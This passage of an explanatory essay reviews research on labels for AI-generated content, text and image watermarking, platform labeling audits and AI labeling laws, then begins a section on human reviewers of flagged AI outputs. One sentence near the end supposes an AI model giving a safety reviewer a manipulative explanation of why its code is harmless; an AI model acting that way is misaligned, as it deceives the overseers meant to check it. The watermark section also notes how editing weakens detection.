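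Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced it significantly more than "AI-Generated," which seems to favor harm-based wording. But in the second, telling people that AI had generated the image worked about as well as warning them that it could mislead, and doing both had the largest effect. All the participants saw a post, so these results compare labeled with unlabeled posts and cannot show how much of the images' influence remained.

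The labels had less effect on what people said they would do. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" changed willingness to share by only −0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.08), while the other three labels made people less willing to share, like or search for more information. In the second experiment, the differences between labels were smaller, and the AI label's effect on sharing was −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04). A label that leaves sharing unchanged may suit a platform that only wants to inform people, but not one that wants to stop fakes from spreading.

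Participants seem to have read even the process-based labels as warnings that the content might be misleading. On average, they said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. This reading was correct for the images in the experiments, which were all misleading, but it would have misled participants about an AI image illustrating a true story.

Fact-checkers' labels give more information than either kind, because they show that somebody has examined a claim and found it false. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that such labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and sharing by 25%. Even among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the labels reduced belief by 13% and sharing by 17%. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that a "false"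 label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times as much as an AI label did.

A platform cannot get this extra strength from wording alone. If it put "could mislead people" on every AI-generated image without checking them, the warning would often be wrong.

Some disclaimers that seem stronger actually make AI-generated text more credible. *Always Check Important Information!* reports that a basic disclaimer did not change the text's credibility, but a disclaimer about AI's limitations raised it, and so did one about AI's strengths. Perhaps admitting possible errors makes a text seem more honest.

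More detail about how AI was involved may not help either. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often but trust the news less. Readers still said they preferred the detail. *Unspectacular Feed* proposes a system that would let creators mark which parts of an image AI generated and explain why they used it. In a small test, 15 viewers used this information to assess posts, but viewers who approved of a creator's openness did not necessarily trust the image.

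### How many people notice?

A label's wording has no effect on people who overlook the label. Laura König and colleagues tested this in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, in which 774 adults in Germany read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. Half of the participants were given a version that included the note "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

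*Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only about 42% of the people shown the note later said, when asked, that the text had mentioned its author. Of these 159 people, 85% correctly named ChatGPT or AI, so only about 35% of the labeled group correctly remembered the source. Some of the others may have read the note and forgotten it, because the question came after they had rated the text and summarized it for a friend.

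The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text, or on whether they intended to share it or follow its advice. This is weak evidence about what people do when they notice a label. With about 387 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If only 42% of readers noticed the note, it would have had to change those readers' ratings by almost half a standard deviation to produce that average difference. The text was also accurate, so readers had little reason to distrust it.

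A label can also disappear the first time someone retells the content in their own words. Of the 569 people who summarized the text in a message to a friend, only 17 mentioned AI. About half of the participants had seen no note, but most of those who had seen one did not pass it on.

Labels are fairly easy to make more prominent. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment remembered its conspicuous AI label. Wittenberg and colleagues used only a small banner, and some participants said they had missed it at first. The researchers suggest testing screens that hide the content until the viewer has seen a warning. But if readers treat an AI label as a sign of falsehood, a more prominent label will also make more of them doubt true content.

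### When should the label appear?

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, compared three times to show a fact-checker's verdict on a headline. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, alongside it, or just after rating it, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

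Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misjudged a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased misjudgments by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. These results contradict the prediction from research on the sleeper effect that an early label should last longer. Brashier and her colleagues suggest that a tag works like feedback on a test, because someone who has just committed to an answer is more likely to remember whether it was right.

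The result may not carry over to AI labels. For true headlines, tags shown afterward worked clearly better than tags shown alongside, but for false headlines they were not significantly better, and an AI label does not certify that content is true. Participants also had to judge each headline before they saw the tag. Brashier and colleagues point out that people scrolling through a feed may form only a weak impression of a headline, which would give them less to correct.

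If a label comes late, people can also share a fake before they learn what it is. An early label can prevent this. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tested a forceful early label that covered a false headline and its picture until the reader clicked to acknowledge the warning. Other readers saw a warning below the headline or on the next page. The warnings helped briefly, but people's bias toward news that suited their party later returned.

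Researchers know less about what happens when people see labels every day. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that labels lose some of their effect with repeated exposure, but each of their participants saw only one label. Brashier and colleagues expect rare tags to be more memorable because they are more surprising. If so, requiring labels on every AI-assisted post could make them less effective on the few posts where they matter.

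### Adding a correction

Explaining what is wrong with a particular post gives people less reason to doubt other posts than a general warning does. It should also do more to correct beliefs about that post, judging by the debriefing research and the experiment on trickle-down economics.

People may also trust a correction more when it gives reasons. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared short flags on misleading posts with notes that explained why the posts were misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the fact-check averaged 0.57 for a flag from other users, 0.59 for a flag from experts and 0.63 for an explanatory note. The differences are small, and these scores don't measure whether people believed the post.

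Corrections can also benefit from clear labels. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* reports experiments in which people read fake news and later read real news that corrected it. When the researchers labeled the corrections, people were less likely to misremember details of the fake story as part of the real one.

Pairing a label with a specific correction is probably the best way to strengthen it without casting doubt on true content. The drawback is that someone has to investigate each claim, while software can add an "AI-generated" label to millions of posts.

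### The implied truth effect

When some false items carry a warning, people may infer that the rest have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that this inference can be rational. Suppose half of the headlines in a feed are false, and fact-checkers examine three-quarters of all headlines and mark every false one they find. Out of 100 headlines, 50 are true and unmarked, and 12 or 13 are false but unmarked because no one examined them. An unmarked headline therefore has about an 80% chance of being true, up from 50% without any marks, and the unmarked false headlines gain this credibility along with the true ones.

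In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers." On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by about 0.03 and raised that of untagged headlines, whether true or false, by about 0.01. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

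The second experiment used a bolder warning, stamping "FALSE" in red across the pictures of three-quarters of the false headlines. The researchers told participants that headlines without a stamp were either unchecked or true. Among 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content, 29.8% were willing to share a false headline when no headlines were stamped. When some were stamped, that figure fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for unstamped false ones.

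Because the stamps covered most of the false headlines, willingness to share false headlines still fell overall, to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size while the stamps became rarer, the harm would outweigh the benefit once fewer than about 32% of false headlines had a stamp. In practice the implied truth effect would probably shrink too, since readers can infer little from a missing stamp when fact-checkers examine few headlines.

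When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because an unstamped headline was now clearly one that nobody had checked. The nearest equivalent for AI labels is a notice on authentic footage, such as YouTube's "Captured with a camera." But such a notice would not certify the caption, which can be false even when the footage is real.

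### Do AI labels have the same effect?

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested AI labels by showing 24 posts to 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Each post made a true or false claim and was illustrated with either a human-made or an AI-generated image. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. For the last group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts.

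The labels helped slightly with the posts they were meant for. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with an AI image when the image was labeled, and 82.1% when it wasn't. But in the two groups that saw labels, people were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth.

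As a result, people became slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with a statistic called sensitivity, which is zero for someone who is guessing and does not depend on a general tendency to believe or disbelieve. It averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence that labels made people worse overall is weaker than the evidence that they shifted people's errors from one kind of post to another.

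Altay and Gilardi did not find that AI labels on some headlines made unlabeled ones more believable or affected people's general trust in news or journalists. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images and text may mislead people in different ways. The evidence that AI labels make true content less believable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make unlabeled falsehoods more believable.

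The effect of an AI label can also depend on the surrounding content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. An experiment that shows each person a single post may therefore miss part of a label's effect.

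### How a label can work and still do harm

A label can reduce belief in fakes and still make people's judgment worse overall. Consider a hypothetical feed of 20 posts, 12 true and eight false. Four of the true posts and two of the false ones have AI-generated images, and the rest have photographs. Without labels, people believe 70% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones.

The platform then labels every AI-generated image. People become 20 percentage points less likely to believe a labeled post and 5 points more likely to believe an unlabeled one. A judgment is correct if someone believes a true post or rejects a false one.

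| Posts | Number | Believed before labels | Believed after labels | Correct judgments before | Correct judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, AI image (labeled) | 4 | 70% | 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| True, photograph | 8 | 70% | 75% | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| False, AI image (labeled) | 2 | 30% | 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| False, photograph | 6 | 30% | 35% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Total | 20 | | | 14.0 | 13.7 |

Belief in the AI-generated fakes falls by two thirds, and an experiment that showed people only those posts would call the label a success. But the average person now judges 13.7 posts correctly instead of 14. The change is:

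0.20 × (labeled false − labeled true) + 0.05 × (unlabeled true − unlabeled false)

For this feed, that is 0.20 × (2 − 4) + 0.05 × (8 − 6) = −0.3. The first term is negative whenever more of the labeled posts are true than false. A stronger label makes that term larger in magnitude, so it helps in a feed where most AI images are deceptive and does more damage in one where most are harmless illustrations.

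If the platform labeled only the two AI-generated fakes, the same formula would give 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × (12 − 6) = 0.7, and people would judge 14.7 posts correctly. But the platform would have to know which posts were false, as fact-checkers do, not just which images came from AI.

The total also counts every mistake equally. Believing a fabricated video of a candidate just before an election could do far more harm than doubting a true story illustrated with an AI-generated picture of a cat. A platform might reasonably accept a few more mistakes overall to prevent the most damaging ones.

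### When a label makes misinformation more credible

In this invented feed, the label at least lowers belief in labeled fakes. Lin and Zhang found that a label raised belief in false posts, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, basing four on correct information and four on debunked rumors. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI."

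The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of misinformation. The increase appears to have been about 0.7 points, if the coefficient the researchers report for misinformation is the interaction between the notice and the type of post. The drop for correct posts was larger among people with more negative attitudes toward AI.

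Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false but factual-sounding claim more credible. They also suggest that people see AI as cold, which makes them value its explanations of correct information less.

The way they chose the posts allows a simpler explanation. After a pretest, they kept only correct posts rated above 3.5 and misinformation rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice merely made participants less sure of their judgment, it would have pulled ratings toward the middle of the scale, lowering them for correct posts and raising them for misinformation.

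Either way, the notice made people worse at separating good health information from bad. It is unclear how common this is. The experiment used only eight short texts, and image experiments by Wittenberg and Höltervennhoff found that labels lowered belief in false claims. Lin and Zhang propose, but did not test, adding a second notice saying that nobody has independently verified the information. The closest test is of Wittenberg and colleagues' combined label, which had the largest effect on belief but appeared only on misleading images.

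### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that the video is AI-generated, and some people will believe him.

In five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. This worked mainly when people had read about the scandal, and was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video. Video may offer less protection against such false denials as AI-generated video becomes more realistic and familiar.

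People who hear that a video is fake can seldom check by looking harder, so they usually need to rely on another source. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) told some of their British participants that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Just 21.6% of those warned picked out only the deepfake, and the rest wrongly picked at least one genuine video. No unwarned group answered the same question, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes the warning caused.

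A mistaken label can help a liar discredit real content. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a false warning made a genuine confession less convincing. A politician who could get a platform to label a real video as AI-generated would not have to persuade people himself that it was fake.

Accurate labels could also make it harder to believe a politician who falsely claims that a real video is AI-generated. If people expect platforms to label AI-generated videos, they have some reason to think that an unlabeled video is real. The same inference produces the implied truth effect, and whether it helps or misleads people depends on how many fakes escape labeling. The politician's claim is plausible if many fakes circulate without a label, but if nearly all of them carry one, he has to explain why this video does not.

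## What can watermarking and labeling laws achieve?

Laws in several countries now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, which could reduce the number of unlabeled fakes. But a viewer sees a label only if the mark survives and a platform reads it and displays a notice.

### One picture on its way to the screen

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested this chain in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked ten AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street, checked the files for hidden marks, and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

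That picture carried a watermark called SynthID. According to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google developed SynthID and works on it with other companies, including OpenAI. An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive when a platform compresses the file.

The picture also carried signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the image. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It uses a "manifest," which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Software can check who signed the statements and whether anyone has since altered them or the picture. A manifest can hold much more detail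 than a watermark, but it is easier to lose because a screenshot copies only the picture and most platforms discard the manifest when someone uploads a file.

A missing manifest doesn't show whether a picture is genuine or fake, and a valid one doesn't show that the picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from its authenticity, meaning whether it truthfully represents real events. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a flood that someone later posts with the wrong city's name.

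Twenty-four hours after the upload, Instagram and X had labeled the ChatGPT picture, but TikTok had not. TikTok says it looks for C2PA metadata, which the picture carried, so in this case labeling failed at the detection step.

The researchers then downloaded copies of their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their own companies' watermarks. Someone who saves such a picture and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on the watermark without the manifest, and the next platform may not look for it. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many platforms check for C2PA metadata, but that nothing guarantees they will add a detector for every company's watermark.

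Even a platform that detects a mark may not label the content where viewers will easily see it. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without opening the description.

All of these breaks can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Someone who wants to deceive people can also remove or damage the marks, or use a generator that doesn't add any.

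### How software recognizes marked text

Text can carry a watermark in its choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at most steps several tokens would make sense. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method in 2023 that uses a secret key and the previous token to determine a favored set of tokens, which covers a share γ of the vocabulary. The method makes the model more likely to choose tokens from this set. The set changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern.

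A detector with the key can reconstruct each set and count how many of the text's T tokens fall in the favored ones. Call this number g. Someone writing without the key would hit the favored sets about γT times by luck. The detector calculates how far g exceeds this number, measured in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose the favored set always covers half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and the text has 100 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 50 favored tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the detector counts 70, then z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

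Editing weakens this evidence quickly. If someone rewrites half of the 100-token text in their own words, about 35 of the 50 remaining tokens and 25 of the 50 new ones will be favored. The total of 60 gives z = 2, which about one in 40 unmarked texts would reach by chance. Short texts are also hard to identify. A 20-token post with the same 70% share of favored tokens has a z of only 1.8. The watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice of words, such as when it quotes a law.

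A platform that scans for watermarks has to choose the score above which it flags a post as AI-generated. At a threshold of z = 4, a scan of 10 million human-written posts would wrongly flag a few hundred. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer but miss more AI text. A high score is evidence only that a particular model produced the text. It doesn't show whether the text is true or whether an editor checked it.

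### How often do platforms show a label?

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice posted AI-generated content to five platforms and counted the labels. The table compares its results with those of Rijsbosch and colleagues. The March figures come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Audit | Content posted | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|
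| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best performer |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

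In another test in 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. None kept the metadata, according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description.

Platforms seem to have improved since then. The rise in Instagram's labeling rate from 14% to 82% likely overstates the improvement, because the latest audit posted only 17 files there and used a different mix of tools. But at least some of the improvement is probably real, because Instagram labeled all five files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which Indicator had also used.

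Many labeling failures happen because companies use different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that in March, Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had used an older type of metadata instead of C2PA's. In September, Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labeled.

These tests are close to a best case, because the auditors left the marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts already in circulation, found with search terms such as "war," "flood" and "trump," and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes. The platform had labeled only 14 of the 43, or 33%. With so few posts, the true labeling rate for such content could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Deepfakes in the study's full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

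The difference between 61% and 33% is what one would expect if people who want to deceive avoid or remove marks, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the circulating posts came from many tools and some were older. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they could not identify as AI-generated carried an AI label, and if those labels were correct, the platforms detected AI content that trained observers missed.

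Viewers who suspect that an unlabeled image is AI-generated often have no detector to check it with. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies in August 2026, after laws requiring such tools took effect. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

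### What do the laws require?

Four of the most important sets of rules all combine hidden marks with visible labels, but they differ in who has to do what.

| Jurisdiction | Applies from | Hidden marks | Visible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026 (marking by existing systems: 2 December 2026) | AI providers mark audio, images, video and text | Professional users label deepfakes and some text on public matters |
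| China | 1 September 2025 | Required in metadata | Required |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Required where technically feasible | Required, and must be prominent |
| California | 2 August 2026 (platforms: 1 January 2027) | Large AI services mark images, video and audio | AI services must offer users the option |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI and to mark their systems' output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Deployers, the organizations and professionals who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. The European Commission explains that they must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People must receive these notices by the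 time they first encounter the content.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. This extension did not apply to visible labels. Content published before 2 August does not have to be labeled, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies, according to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*.

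The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how to comply. Providers who sign it commit to using both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offering a free detector, according to a summary by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. By 2 February 2027, they must also have a common way to find out which company's detector to use for a given file. The code also offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organizations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026, including 103 that signed the part for providers. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Midjourney, Runway or TikTok.

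The EU's AI Act leaves a gap in labeling because it does not cover people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes. If a private individual makes a deepfake of a politician with ChatGPT and posts it on TikTok, Article 50 of the Act requires OpenAI to mark the file, but it doesn't require anyone to show viewers a label. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels as one way to do so but doesn't directly require them.

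China's measures give platforms more specific duties. The government issued them on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks. If they find none but the uploader declares AI use, or the platform detects signs of it, they must label the upload as possible or suspected AI-generated content. These labels convey uncertainty better than a plain "AI-generated" label, but viewers may not know how to respond to them.

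India's government proposed in October 2025 that labels cover at least 10% of an image. The final rules of February 2026 dropped the fixed size and require only that labels be prominent. Large platforms must ask people who upload content whether it is synthetic, and take technical steps to check their answers.

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users an optional visible label and provide a free detector. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and avoid knowingly removing it. Removal of this data was the most common failure in the audits, so repeating their upload tests in 2027 would be a good check on whether the law works.

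### Which aims can these rules serve?

The European Commission says the EU's rules help people recognize AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation." Labels do more to reduce deception than manipulation, which is a different problem.

There is little good evidence that labeling laws can undo the persuasive effect of AI-generated content. Telling people that an AI wrote an argument barely changes how much it persuades them, and a notice that they are talking to a chatbot usually repeats what they already know. Better compliance with the laws would not help, because nearly everybody in the experiments behind these results saw or believed the label.

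Labels have a clearer benefit when they expose fabricated evidence. In the deepfake experiments, a specific warning removed roughly a third to two thirds of a fake accusation's influence. But those warnings told viewers that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake, whereas a small "AI" icon could equally mean that a campaign had used AI to tidy up the background. The fakes that most need a label are also the least likely to have one, because their makers have a reason to avoid it.

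Signed metadata may be more useful for defending genuine evidence. If a journalist films a politician taking a bribe with a camera that signs its recordings, she can produce the original file when he says that AI made the video. The signature would make his claim much harder to believe, though it would not prove that the money was a bribe. This works even if few viewers check the signature, as long as editors and courts do.

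Wrong labels undermine this aim. In May 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label began to appear on real photographs retouched with AI tools. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info," as Rijo recounts. The new wording is vaguer, so it is less often false but also less informative. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a platform mislabels human-made work. YouTube has a reasonable compromise, which lets creators remove a label that comes from its own detection system but not one based on a more reliable mark.

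**Respecting a right to know.** Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, in a statement reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). A label can respect this right without changing anyone's opinion, so an R of 100% doesn't count against it. But people do have to notice the label and understand it. A conspicuous label does well by this standard, while the notice in the German experiment with texts on nutrition did badly, since only about a third of readers remembered it.

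The EU exempts AI-generated text from labeling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If readers have a right to know that AI wrote an article, it's unclear why they lose it when an editor reads the article first. The exemption makes more sense if the purpose of labeling is accountability, because readers of a reviewed article already have someone to blame for errors. The exemption also means that readers can't assume an unlabeled article was written by a human.

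**Tracing abuse.** When someone uses AI to harass or defraud a person, investigators want to know which system made the material and who used it. A specialist has to be able to find the mark, but ordinary viewers don't need to notice it. Watermarks are promising because the ones that Google's and OpenAI's tools look for survived uploading when most metadata didn't. But a watermark usually identifies the company rather than the customer, so investigators also need the company's records, and the EU code makes logging optional. The code also discourages putting private information in the metadata, which is reasonable because a mark that identified every user would expose dissidents as well as fraudsters. It remains unclear how often tracing succeeds.

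**Filtering before exposure.** Software can read a watermark before anyone sees a post, and the platform can then remove the post, recommend it less or hold it for review. People who never see a fake (group C in the residual-influence formula) have nothing to disregard, so filtering avoids all the psychological difficulties that make labels fall short.

Some platforms already limit the reach of AI-generated content. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that LinkedIn now recommends low-quality AI posts less often, and that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the moderation decisions that Instagram has to report under EU law. About 9% of those from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and in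 almost every such case Instagram removed or demoted the content. The database of these decisions has no separate category for labeling, so it can't show how often Instagram labeled such content.

However, a watermark shows only that content is AI-generated, not whether it is harmful. In the invented feed of 20 posts described earlier, four true posts and two false ones had AI-generated images. A platform that hid all six would hide twice as many true posts as false ones. Hiding true posts is worse than labeling them, because viewers can still read a labeled post and judge it for themselves. It would be more sensible to use watermarks to decide what humans check first. If a video carries an AI watermark, appears to show a real politician committing a crime and is spreading quickly, a platform could slow its spread until a fact-checker has looked at it.

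For some material, lawmakers no longer rely on disclosure. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. With a label, viewers would know that such an image is fake, but this would do little for the person it depicts.

### The case for imperfect rules

Defenders of labeling can accept most of these criticisms and still favor the laws. Their best argument is that a small average effect adds up when millions of people see the same content. Take a fabricated video with 160,000 views, and suppose that without a label it would convince 20% of its viewers, or 32,000 people. Suppose also that a third of such videos carry a label, that half of the viewers notice it, and that it stops 60% of those who would otherwise have been convinced. The share of mistaken believers that labels prevent is then:

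1/3 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 10%

That is 3,200 fewer people per video, on average. Only the number of views and the share of labeled videos come from the audit, so the result is only an illustration. Across thousands of videos, though, a reduction of that size would be worthwhile for such a cheap measure and could matter in a close election.

On the same assumptions, legislators would achieve more by making platforms preserve and display marks than by looking for ideal wording. Labeling 90% of the videos with the existing label would raise the 10% to 27%. A perfect label that stopped everyone who noticed it from being convinced would raise it to only 17%, because most viewers would still see no label.

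This argument is sound but incomplete, because labels also make some people doubt true content and may make unlabeled fakes more credible. Whether 3,200 fewer mistaken believers per video outweighs these harms depends on how many harmless posts carry the same label. The case is therefore stronger for a rule limited to deceptive deepfakes than for one that covers every AI-assisted picture.

Disclosure can also be useful even if it doesn't reduce the content's influence. A reader may want to know that a machine wrote a condolence letter or a newspaper column because she cares about who is speaking to her. Journalists can use labels to count how often campaigns use AI. A labeling requirement is also simpler to enforce than defamation law, because a missing label is a violation in itself, while defamation requires proof that a campaign's video was false and harmful.

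Lawmakers need to be clear about what they are promising. If a government presents labels as a protection against manipulation, people may feel safe when they are not, and the government may delay measures that would protect them better.

### Would it help to name the sponsor and the purpose?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who found that disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence, suggest that lawmakers look to the EU's rules on political advertising. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, requires political ads to be identifiable as such and to name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target an ad, the people who see it must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but similar rules could require a persuasive chatbot to reveal who is paying for it, what position it will defend and what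 instructions it has.

A notice disclosing a campaign's intent would give people information that an AI label lacks. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the plain AI label had no such effect. A campaign that expects this reaction might decide not to conceal its aims. Honest persuaders would also have to disclose their purpose, so a health agency that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might persuade fewer people of something true.

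Deployers can lie about their chatbots' instructions. In the experiment, the notice quoted the chatbot's real instructions because the researchers controlled both. But a company that wanted to turn people against a new tax could describe its chatbot as a neutral guide to public finance. That might be worse than no notice, since users who are told a chatbot is neutral have less reason to be on guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize this problem and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

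How well an audit could work depends on what the deployer has to disclose. Payment records can reveal a sponsor, although a front organization can hide one. Instructions are also fairly easy to check if the chatbot runs on a large AI company's servers, because the company could store them and produce the notice automatically. Purpose is the hardest to verify, because a deployer could write neutral instructions and still slant the chatbot by giving it only one side's documents or by training it on selected examples. A deployer that runs a model on its own computers could hide the instructions, documents and training from an AI company.

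Auditors could instead test the chatbot's behavior by asking it about the tax many times, posing as different users, and measuring whether its answers consistently favor one side. If they do, the claim of neutrality is false regardless of its instructions. Such a test wouldn't catch an operation that hides abroad or runs for only a few days before an election. But it could make lying risky for parties, companies and advocacy groups with money and a reputation to lose, which are also the deployers most likely to obey a disclosure law.

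## Can a human overseer discount an AI output that has been flagged?

Many safety rules require a person to make the final decision on doubtful AI outputs. A doctor may read a diagnosis that the software marks as uncertain, and an official may read a risk score known to be unreliable for some applicants. A content moderator may judge a post that a filter has flagged as possibly false. A safety reviewer at an AI company may read a model's explanation of why its code is harmless, with a note that the explanation could be manipulative. These reviewers usually have to read the output to judge it, whereas a social media user can scroll past a labeled video.

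An uncertain AI diagnosis is often correct, so it is also harder to specify how much it should influence a reviewer than it is for a deepfake. Reviewers can make mistakes by ignoring good advice as well as through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking.

### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists study advice by asking people for an initial estimate, showing them someone else's, and asking for a final one. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, gives the usual measure of how far the advice moved them:

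weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of cancer. An AI gives an estimate of 80%, flagged as low confidence, and she settles on 52%. Her weight of advice is (52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 12/40, or 0.30. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the AI's estimate and 1 if she had adopted it.

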